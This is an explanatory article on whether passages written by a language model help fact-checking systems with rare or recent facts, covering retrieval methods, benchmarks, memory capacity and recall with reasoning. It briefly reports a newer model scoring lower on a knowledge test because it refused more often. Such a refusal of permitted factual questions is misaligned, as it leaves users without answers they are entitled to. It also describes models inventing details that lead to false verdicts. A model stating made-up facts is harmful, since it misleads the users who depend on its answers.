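# Can text written by a language model help with rare or new facts? Memory, hallucination and evidence retrieval

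## Checking a claim, and the two uses of a passage the model writes

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a written claim agrees with the available evidence. It can take over part of the work from journalists and moderators, who cannot check everything by hand. Most current systems rely on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of documents to produce text. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone, without search or supplied documents.

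A language model can write a fluent paragraph about a claim from memory. Researchers call this a pseudo-document or a hypothetical document; a plainer term is a generated passage. A developer can use the passage to search for real documents or treat the passage itself as evidence. Both uses rely on the model's memory, which is least useful for facts that few documents mention and facts newer than the training data.

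### From a claim to a verdict

A claim-checking system takes a claim and a document store, the collection it can search. Evidence retrieval picks a handful of documents or passages from the store, and verdict prediction compares them with the claim and returns a label. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lists four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence. Some benchmarks also use the last label for cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context.

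The claim "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" is famous, and any general store of documents will support it. Two other claims concern the Harsk Maritime Museum, which is invented. The first is that the museum was founded in 1962. Its own page says it opened in 1958, so the right verdict is "refuted". The second is that the museum closed after a fire in November 2026. Here the right verdict depends on the age of the store. A local news report from that month would support the claim, but if the store was compiled in 2025, the system should answer "not enough evidence".

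The line between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" is partly a convention. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) asked their annotators to err on the side of caution. Under their rules, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships.

Either step can fail, and a final accuracy figure does not show which one did. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the evidence for 293 claims through a system that ran on one open model with 9 billion parameters. With very small stores that held only the annotators' evidence, a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, yet accuracy was only 81%, 74% and 65% on the three sets of claims. The system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the annotators had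 labelled supported or refuted, and in 33 of those cases the judging model had received the full evidence. The model abstained in 15 of the 33, and the system's validation rules overrode its verdict in the other 18. Accuracy was a further 17 to 29 points lower with full-size stores. A better search query can only prevent errors that arise before the judging model reads anything. The team had used the 293 claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not hold for new ones.

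### Niche facts, novel facts and hard questions

A niche fact existed before the model's training ended but appears in few of the training documents. For example, the museum's founding date might appear only on a town website and in a regional guidebook. A novel fact arose or was first published after the training data ends. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

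The two kinds of fact need different remedies. The weights may hold something about the museum's origins, possibly the right year, and a better prompt might bring it out. But no prompt can get information about the fire from a model with a cutoff in mid-2026, which can only guess or describe the museum as open. A new fact can later become a niche one, as the fire will for a later model that trains on the news reports.

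Some claims are hard to check because they require combining facts, even when each fact is well known. One claim in the benchmark that Thorne and colleagues built is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it takes two Wikipedia pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives that county's rank. About 17% of the claims in that benchmark need evidence from more than one sentence. A model that writes at length before answering may do better on such a claim because it can put both facts in its text and then combine them. A developer could not conclude from that gain that writing would help with the museum, where the model may never have stored the missing date.

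### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence on generated passages comes from three benchmarks, which are public sets of claims with known answers. All three include gold evidence, the material that human annotators marked as settling a claim.

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote these by extracting statements from Wikipedia and altering many, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. The dataset's store holds the introductory sections of about 5.4 million Wikipedia pages, and its gold evidence consists of individual sentences from those sections.

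*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 short scientific claims. Trained annotators wrote claims from sentences that cite earlier research, and an expert wrote negated versions to obtain false ones. The claims are checked against a store of 5,183 paper abstracts, and the gold evidence is the smallest group of sentences in an abstract that justifies the verdict.

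*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already examined. The gold evidence is a set of questions and answers that annotators wrote from web pages. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), the document store released with the dataset holds roughly 1,000 web articles for each claim.

FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC are too old to test a current model on novel facts. FEVER's source sentences come from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia, SciFact appeared in 2020, and the latest AVeriTeC claims date from December 2021. Schlichtkrull and colleagues split AVeriTeC by date so that a model trained only on earlier text could not have read about the test claims, but this doesn't work for models trained on later text. FEVER and SciFact also tend to underrepresent niche facts. Thorne and colleagues sampled about 50,000 popular pages for FEVER,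 and Wadden and colleagues started from articles with at least ten citations for SciFact.

The benchmarks penalise a verdict that comes without evidence. Thorne and colleagues' baseline system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to return the right sentences. AVeriTeC likewise gives no credit for a verdict when the system's evidence falls below a set similarity to the annotators' evidence.

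### Keyword search and dense retrieval

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The standard formula is BM25:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query $q$. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for a word that occurs in few documents and small for a common one. The term $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, and avgdl is the average length in the store. The constant $b$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the formula penalizes long documents, and $k_1$ sets how much repeating a word raises the score. Stanford's textbook page *Okapi BM25* recommends a $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies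 its IDF by 1, two occurrences by 1.375 and ten by 1.96, and the factor never exceeds 2.2 however often the word occurs.

Rare words therefore have the most influence on which documents are returned. Suppose that "Harsk", the name of a town, occurs in 10 documents out of a million and "museum" in 20,000. The simplest version of IDF is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In base 10, this gives "Harsk" a weight of 5 and "museum" a weight of 1.7. A query about the museum in Harsk will mostly return documents that contain "Harsk".

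Keyword search is weak at finding evidence that is worded differently from the claim. Thorne and colleagues give the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" can refute. The two share little beyond "Kauai" and "island", and the claim doesn't mention Hawaii. A passage about Kauai that a model writes from memory very probably would, so adding it to the query could help the search find the evidence.

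Dense retrieval is another approach to the same problem. A neural network, the dense retriever, turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. The system computes the document vectors in advance, then computes the query's vector and returns the documents with the closest vectors, often measured by the cosine of the angle between them. In an example from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), this method can match a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings to a passage that mentions only "the villain Sauron". Dense retrieval has more trouble with names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) notes that a dense retriever places "OKC" near "Oklahoma City" but may not connect the misspelling "Montegomery" with "Montgomery", which a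 comparison of short letter sequences does easily. In the same tests, dense retrieval alone missed more of the true matches among short names. This weakness affects searches for niche claims, because often only a name distinguishes the right document from similar ones.

Whether dense retrieval or BM25 works better has changed with the models. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) compared ten systems on 18 datasets and found that dense retrievers often did worse than BM25 on kinds of text they had not trained on. In *RARE* (2026), a commercial dense model from OpenAI found 93% of the required information in its top ten results on general Wikipedia text, against 65% for BM25. Its lead was smaller where documents closely resemble one another, at 61% against 49% on legal texts and 82% against 76% on patents. Many systems now run both methods and merge the results.

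### Scoring a search

Suppose two documents in the store settle the claim about the museum's founding. They are the museum's own page and the minutes of the council meeting that approved its opening. A search returns these five results.

| Rank | Document | Gold evidence | Weight of the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harsk ferry timetable | no | 1.00 |
| 2 | The museum's own page | yes | 0.63 |
| 3 | Guide to lighthouses near Harsk | no | 0.50 |
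| 4 | History of a different maritime museum | no | 0.43 |
| 5 | Council minutes | yes | 0.39 |

Recall@k is the share of the gold documents that appear among the first k results. Recall@5 is 2/2, or 1, and Recall@3 is 1/2.

NDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also takes account of order. Each rank has a weight of 1/log₂(rank + 1). The score is the sum of the weights of the ranks that hold gold documents, divided by the highest possible sum, which here would come from gold documents at ranks 1 and 2. NDCG@5 is therefore (0.63 + 0.39) / (1.00 + 0.63), or 0.62. Moving both gold documents to the top would raise it to 1 and leave Recall@5 unchanged. Manning and Nayak's Stanford lecture slides, *Evaluation*, instead use a weight of 1/log₂(rank) from rank 2 on, which gives the same list a score of 0.72, so NDCG figures are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

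Thakur and colleagues chose NDCG for their benchmark because recall ignores rank. For claim checking, recall is arguably more useful, since the judging model reads the whole short list anyway. Pavlíček and colleagues also treat finding a passage as more important than where it ranks. Neither measure fits AVeriTeC directly, because its annotators wrote their evidence in their own words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore match each reference question and answer with the closest question and answer from the system and score how similar the texts are.

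### The passage as a query and the passage as evidence

A generated passage can enter this process before the search or after it. Before the search, it serves as all or part of the query. Query expansion means adding text to a query so that it matches relevant documents better, and generation-augmented retrieval means searching for real documents with the help of a generated passage. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced HyDE, which searches with the vector of a generated passage. *Query2doc* (2023) joins the passage to the original query, usually for keyword search. Both methods discard the passage after the search. Gao and colleagues accept that it may contain false details, because the search returns only real documents.

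The passage can serve as evidence after the search or instead of it. The judging model reads the passage, alone or with retrieved documents, and bases its verdict on it.

An error in the passage has a different effect in each use. When asked about the museum, the model writes that it was founded in 1962 in a converted lighthouse. Used as a query, this passage still contains "Harsk", "maritime" and "museum", which match the real page. It also contains "lighthouse", a fairly rare word that BM25 weights heavily, so the guide to lighthouses moves up the list. If the museum's page stays in the top five, the judging model uses "1958" and "former customs house" from that page to refute the claim, and the error does no harm. If the page drops to sixth place, the system will probably answer "not enough evidence". This failure is visible, and the system can search again with the claim alone.

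Used as evidence, the same sentence leads to a false verdict. The judging model matches the museum's founding date of 1962 to the claim and returns "supported", and the user has no source to check for the mistake. The agreement is also weak evidence, since the prompt already contained the year 1962 and the model that wrote the sentence may have repeated it. Yoon and colleagues had to remove sentences that repeated the claim before they could analyse the rest of their generated passages.

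A model trained before the museum fire may write that the museum is open all year. If the search query also includes the claim, the words "fire" and "November 2026" can still lead to the news report. But a judging model that reads the outdated passage as evidence could conclude that the true claim is false. For the Eiffel Tower claim, neither use does harm, because the passage is almost certainly right.

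Some developers design their systems to exclude the second use. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the model's intermediate answers may shape the next query, but the judging model receives only passages from the store. This rule is a disadvantage when the store has no relevant page for a claim, because a generated passage would then be the only relevant text to read. Whether reading it would be better than answering "not enough evidence" depends on how often a model's memory of rare facts is correct.

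## How much a model can know about rare and recent facts

What a model can state about a fact from memory depends on how many training documents mention it, how much information the weights can hold, and when the training data ends, none of which a better prompt can change.

### How often a fact appears in the training data

Training adjusts a model's weights so that each stretch of training text becomes a little more probable. A fact that appears in ten thousand documents changes the weights in roughly the same direction ten thousand times, while one that appears in two documents changes them only twice, and later updates from unrelated text can overwrite the change. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys this research and describes two further causes. The software that splits text into units for the model usually keeps a common English word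 whole but breaks a rare name into fragments, which makes the name harder to learn. A model can also do fairly well in training by predicting a typical continuation instead of the true one. After the words "the Harsk Maritime Museum opened in", any year from the past century is a decent prediction, so training does little to teach the model the right one.

The first large measurements date from 2022. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 such documents existed, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The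 counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 randomly sampled matches that the team read contained enough information to answer the question.

Kandpal and colleagues found that questions about rare facts were not harder in themselves, since people who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. As a second test, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training set. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had mostly not learned those answers either.

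*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measures a fact's rarity by the number of monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page. Its dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 types, generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The strongest model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects it scored 19%, not far above the 15% for a model with only 6 billion parameters. Page views are a cruder measure than document counts, but a developer can look them up before querying the model, even when the training data is secret.

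Neither team expected larger models to solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extended their trend line for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents to estimate how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy. They put it at more than 10¹⁸ parameters in one part of the paper and 10¹⁵ in another. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM. Mallen and colleagues expected models of any practical size to remain unreliable on most unpopular subjects.

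More recently, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions. Page views were again a good predictor. Across the 78 questions for which Li had page-view figures, they correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject, a looser measure of fame, correlated at only 0.50 on the larger set of questions about institutions, landmarks and places.

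Li's results also show that models don't know every fact about a famous subject equally well. For the most prominent subjects, models gave the right name 73% of the time when asked to identify them but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge while only a few mention when it opened. The founding years of academic journals were easier than the journals' prominence would predict, which Li attributes to bibliographies repeating such details. Museums' founding years were harder than predicted, and towns' were harder still. Li did not count training documents, so the link to frequency is an inference. The averages include many small models, so they are more useful for comparing how hard facts are than for estimating what the best models know.

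This affects anyone who uses popularity to decide whether to trust a model's memory. A claim about the year a well-known museum opened can be niche even though the museum is not, and models tend to guess on such claims. When models were asked for a year, 37% to 47% of their answers were wrong, compared with under 1% when they were asked for a capital city.

### How many facts the weights can hold

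Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the content of one yes-or-no answer. Identifying one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits. Li gives the example of a founding year, which takes about 9 bits if it could be any year from 1500 to 2025.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of fact a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Since the values were random, no model could work them out, and the information in them was known exactly:

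$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits per person}$$

The factors are the numbers of possible values for each attribute, such as 67,200 for birth date. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on short biographies of these people and compared how much each model could reproduce to its number of parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when the training text repeated each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it repeated each fact 100 times. These were facts the models could use to answer questions after some further training, not sentences they could only recite.

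Real training data also contains junk text, which can reduce how many facts a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts junk text with one part useful text, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by another factor of 20. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful passage cut that loss to a factor of 2. In real data, the name of a reliable website at the top of a page could play the same role, but it would not help with a niche fact that appears only on a little-known site.

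In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual models ranging from about 2.9 to 4.2. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. This measures raw storage, and models store facts learned from ordinary sentences less efficiently. When trained on real text, the models memorised until their capacity was full. With more data than that, they learned general patterns and retained less about individual documents.

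Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold at most 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that amount.

The same arithmetic gives a rough limit for a much larger model. Take a trillion parameters, 2 bits per parameter and an assumed cost of 100 bits per fact:

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 2}{100} = 2 \times 10^{10} = 20 \text{ billion facts}$$

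The result depends heavily on the inputs. A figure of 100 bits per fact is high for a single date, since the museum's founding year takes only about 9 bits once the model has stored the museum's name. The higher figure allows for facts that involve unfamiliar names and several details. The table shows how the limit for a trillion parameters changes with the inputs.

| Storage per parameter | Facts at 100 bits each | Facts at 10 bits each |
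|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits (random strings) | 36 billion | 360 billion |
| 2 bits (each fact repeated 1,000 times) | 20 billion | 200 billion |
| 1 bit (repeated 100 times) | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| 0.05 bits (repeated 100 times, amid junk) | 0.5 billion | 5 billion |

The true number of facts will be lower than the storage figure, because the same weights also have to hold grammar, reasoning and programming skills. The storage figures come from models thousands of times smaller, and nobody has repeated the experiments on a model with a trillion parameters.

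Even a model with the lowest capacity in the table would have room for one more museum's founding date. Capacity limits how many facts a model holds, and how often each fact appears in the training data largely determines which ones. If a model doesn't know when the museum in Harsk was founded, it is because billions of other facts appeared more often.

### Testing models on obscure questions

Li designed the 1,400 questions so that a model could answer them only from memory. The easier ones came mostly from a language model and the harder ones from Wikidata and computer science publication databases. Li then sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fifth tier, for example, if a model with a trillion parameters answered it and one with 235 billion did not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six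 could answer.

The table gives the share of questions in each tier that each of three models answered correctly. Llama 3.1 is a small open model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were among the strongest models available in mid-2026.

| Tier | Example question | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Norway? | 97% | 99% | 100% |
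| 2 | Who composed the Enigma Variations? | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | When was the Battle of Hastings? | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | When did the journal *Cancer* first appear? | 26% | 94% | 96% |
| 5 | When did the town of Eliot, Maine, begin? | 3% | 91% | 95% |
| 6 | When did the Museu da Misericórdia open? | 1% | 60% | 67% |
| 7 | In which country is Tadekho Hill? | 1% | 20% | 20% |

The forecasts from 2022 were too pessimistic. Models far smaller than 10¹⁵ parameters now answer more than nine in ten questions in the fifth tier, where the small model almost always fails. Because a large model can recall facts that a small one cannot, testing a claim-checking system with a small model gives little indication of how the system would perform with a large one. But even the strongest models miss a third or more of the questions in the sixth tier and four-fifths of those in the seventh. Questions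 about the museum in Harsk, which has two sources, would probably fall in one of these two tiers.

Across 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li fitted a straight line:

$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + 0.242$$

Here *A* is the average accuracy over the seven tiers and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to *A*. Size accounts for about 91% of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.910).

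Li also asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Small models have become much better at reasoning, and on some benchmarks a model now matches one that was ten times larger three years earlier. If models had become better at storing facts at that pace, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated monthly gain was 0.13 points (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A new small model may therefore reason far better than its predecessor but know no more rare facts. For a developer who plans to rely on generated passages, a model's size is a better guide to its knowledge of rare facts than its score on a reasoning test.

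The method is imprecise, especially when Li uses the formula in reverse to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. The 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-ran the code and found that it replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it did not. They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and later issued a revision that no longer subtracts points for wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. The finding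 about newer models held up under every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried.

Accuracy by tier is more useful for claim checking than the size estimates, but it doesn't distinguish refusals from ignorance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 41% on the fifth tier while the older Opus 4.6 scored 77%, and Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals. Some correct seventh-tier answers are probably lucky guesses, because a question about which country a hill is in has few plausible answers. In the three hardest tiers, 43% of the questions concern computer science researchers, so a model's score may not carry over to local history or medicine.

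### Why a longer passage adds no new facts

Li had the language model GPT-5 write many of the candidate questions. The prompt set a target difficulty, supplied examples, and rotated through eight regions of the world and six subject areas. Whatever the target difficulty, about 82% of the questions were in the two easiest tiers, which a model with 7 billion parameters can mostly answer. Li had to use outside databases for the rest.

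Li's explanation is that a model cannot write questions about facts it has not learned. That must be true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 answered 80% of the questions in the fifth tier and 44% in the sixth. Its weights held many obscure facts, but when the prompt merely asked for something obscure, the model wrote about familiar things.

A model writing a passage about a claim has an advantage, since the prompt names the subject, such as the museum in Harsk. Writing at length before answering can also sometimes help it recall a fact that a short answer would miss. But the passage still depends only on the weights, the prompt and the random choices the software makes when it picks each word. If neither the weights nor the prompt contains the year the museum opened, 1958, the passage can include it only by luck. A model that knows only that the museum probably opened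 in the twentieth century has about one chance in a hundred of naming the right year. A developer who generates twenty passages improves the odds that one of them is right, but has no way to tell which.

Li compared models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and the results support the same conclusion. Over 30 pairs, the mode raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. The gain was largest in the third and fourth tiers, and there was none in the seventh.

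The limit applies to facts that a model would have to look up. A passage can state a new fact if that fact follows from others the model knows. For example, the county and its population rank are enough to determine whether the Rodney King claim is true. But nothing a model could know about Harsk or museums in general implies that this museum opened in 1958.

### Facts near the cutoff and after it

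Documents that mention an event keep accumulating for years. The fire at the museum might produce two news reports in its first week, followed later by coverage of an insurance dispute and a fundraising campaign, a revised Wikipedia article and a new edition of the guidebook. A model whose training data ends in December 2026 would have seen only the first reports, alongside many years of pages that give the museum's opening hours. The fire is a niche fact for that model, even though it happened before the cutoff, and far more of its training documents describe the museum as it was before the fire.

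A model's knowledge therefore thins out well before its stated cutoff. This argument rests on the effects of frequency, and direct measurements are scarce. Li found a similar pattern over decades. Models answered 40% of questions about institutions and places dating from 1900 to 1950, but 26% of those about ones founded since 2000. Li attributes the gap to the shorter time people have had to write about the newer ones. Li has also asked each new generation of models about a student hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 event. The models differ in more than their dates, so this only illustrates how slowly niche facts can reach a model. It is unclear how many months before the cutoff a developer should distrust, and the number will vary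 by topic, since a national election generates far more text in its first week than a small-town fire does in a year.

A model's training data contains no documents about facts that arose after its cutoff. Badhe and colleagues report that models asked about such facts often give outdated information or fail to recognise that something has changed. Adding parameters does not help, because it lets a model retain more of what was in its training data, and the upward line in Li's results describes only facts that were in that data. When a larger model seems to know more about recent events, it is often because it was trained later, so a fair comparison needs two sizes of the same model with the same cutoff.

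A model can still infer some things about the period after its training ended. One trained in 2025 can state that Los Angeles is due to host the 2028 Olympics, because the organisers announced this years ago. If it knows that the museum opened in 1958, it can calculate that the seventieth anniversary falls in 2028. A model can also guess well where few answers are possible. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models could often get a person's nationality from the name alone, and that they tended to answer "red" when asked for the colour of something. A model whose training data did not mention Universitas Imelda Medan could probably place it in Indonesia, but could not infer its founding year, 2019.

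For most other questions, the best guess is that nothing has changed. A museum that was open last year is probably still open. That guess is right about nearly every museum in any given month, but it is wrong about every museum that has just closed. People tend to make claims about closures, resignations and changes in the law, so a model that relies on what usually happens will reject many true claims of this kind.

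The date in a claim is a more reliable clue, and a developer can compare it with the model's cutoff without querying the model.

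## When writing first helps a model recall a fact

When a model gets a fact older than its cutoff wrong, either its weights don't contain the fact or they contain it but the model fails to recall it from the question alone. Writing some text before answering can help mainly in the second case, so a developer needs to know how common that case is.

### Stored facts that a model fails to state

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes with a benchmark called WikiProfile, which has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The team tested 13 models and collected eight answers to every question.

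One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether the fact was encoded, meaning stored in the model's weights, the team gave the model the article's text before Paterson's name and had it continue. A second version ended the same text with a question about the bassist. A fact counted as encoded if the model got either version right more than half the time. The model had to answer without thinking, which is the text many models write before they answer.

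To test recall, the team removed the article text and asked four short questions. Two asked for the bassist, and two named the bassist and asked for the band. The team counted the fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 84% |
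| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14% | 1% | 2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly every fact, but without thinking they failed to recall many of the facts they had encoded, about 26% of the full set for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. Thinking cut those failures to 11% and 12%. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

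The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if a model succeeds on one of two tasks, but recall requires correct answers to all four questions, including the reverse ones. GPT-5 answered both bassist-style questions correctly for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both band-style questions for 74%. A claim checker often needs to recall a fact in only one direction, so it would have fewer recall failures than the table suggests. The last column also makes thinking look slightly more helpful than it is, because it leaves out facts that a model got right without thinking but wrong with it.

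Poor recall was a bigger problem for rare facts than poor encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. It could directly recall 85% of the encoded facts in the popular group and 63% in the unpopular group. Thinking added 20 points for the unpopular group and 11 for the popular one. Rewording the questions made no detectable difference, so merely rephrasing a question about a rare fact is unlikely to help much.

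The encoding test gives the model about a hundred words of relevant Wikipedia text, and the model then produces the fact. A model that writes a passage before answering has to generate similar text itself, and without Wikipedia as the source, the details may be wrong.

### What the extra text contributes

A question about a bassist has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why writing would help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose thinking a user can switch on and off. They asked 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected benchmark, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

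Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are correct, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 5 of 100 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and its lead over direct answering often widened as *k* approached 100. If thinking only made likely answers likelier, this lead should have narrowed with more attempts. Thinking therefore seems to reach answers that a hundred direct attempts rarely produce. However, calculating pass@k requires an answer key to identify correct attempts, and a claim checker has no answer key.

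Breaking a question into parts does not explain the gain. Of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified, 903 concern a single fact. The team found no sign that the more complex questions benefited more, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

The next experiment tested whether the content of the text matters. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a single attempt per question, the model got 20.6% of SimpleQA-Verified right without thinking and 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler lifted its score from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so length contributed. This is probably because a model runs its whole network for every token (a word or part of a word) and can use the results from earlier tokens when it answers, so even meaningless tokens allow more computation. When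 asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, after the filler.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank. Across many attempts, filler never matched real thinking. On a single attempt the difference was small, and real thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same sets of questions.

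To test whether the content of the thinking mattered, the team used a second model to extract the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had stated while thinking. They deleted facts that only repeated the question and statements that gave away the answer. Then they switched thinking off and gave the model the remaining facts with the question. These facts helped much more than meaningless text of the same length and recovered most of the gain from thinking. The facts still helped more than the meaningless text, though by a smaller margin, when the team deleted every fact that mentioned the answer. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming, meaning that related facts in the text make the model more likely to produce the one it needs.

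### The tenth King of Nepal

One question in the study asks who the tenth King of Nepal was. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla", a medieval ruler. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and gave the right answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.

The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, switched thinking off and gave the model the rest of the list. It again answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, the model named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king. The extra computation was enough for the model to name a king from the right dynasty, but it named the right king only when it had the names of the other nine.

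The list may help because few documents number Nepal's kings, while many mention that Birendra succeeded his father, Mahendra. Writing the list lets the model use facts that are common in its training documents instead of recalling a number that rarely appears there. The list also establishes which line of kings to count.

This is a favourable case, because Birendra is well known and only his number is obscure. Writing first may not help with the museum in Harsk. If the weights link the museum's opening to the year the customs house closed, a passage about the building's history could lead the model to 1958. If the weights hold nothing about either event, the same passage won't help the model recall the date.

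### False facts in the model's own text

Priming can also work with false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in up to 100 samples of thinking per question. They then compared samples whose facts were all correct with samples that had at least one incorrect fact.

| Dataset | Correct answers after only correct facts | Correct answers after at least one incorrect fact |
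|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which would create this gap even if the false facts did no harm. The team therefore compared the two groups of samples within each question, using only questions with at least ten samples in each group. They fitted a line to predict the success rate after incorrect facts from the rate after correct ones. A slope of 1 with no offset would mean no difference between the two rates. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

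The within-question gap is therefore much smaller than the raw one, and even the slope may overstate it. A success rate based on ten samples is noisy, and noise in a predictor flattens the fitted line. It is also uncertain whether invented details cause wrong answers, because a model that has already settled on a wrong answer may invent details to fit it.

The checking method is also a problem for niche facts, because the prompt told the checking model to label a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it. A true detail from an old Harsk guidebook that nobody has put online would count as false. The researchers manually checked only 20 facts.

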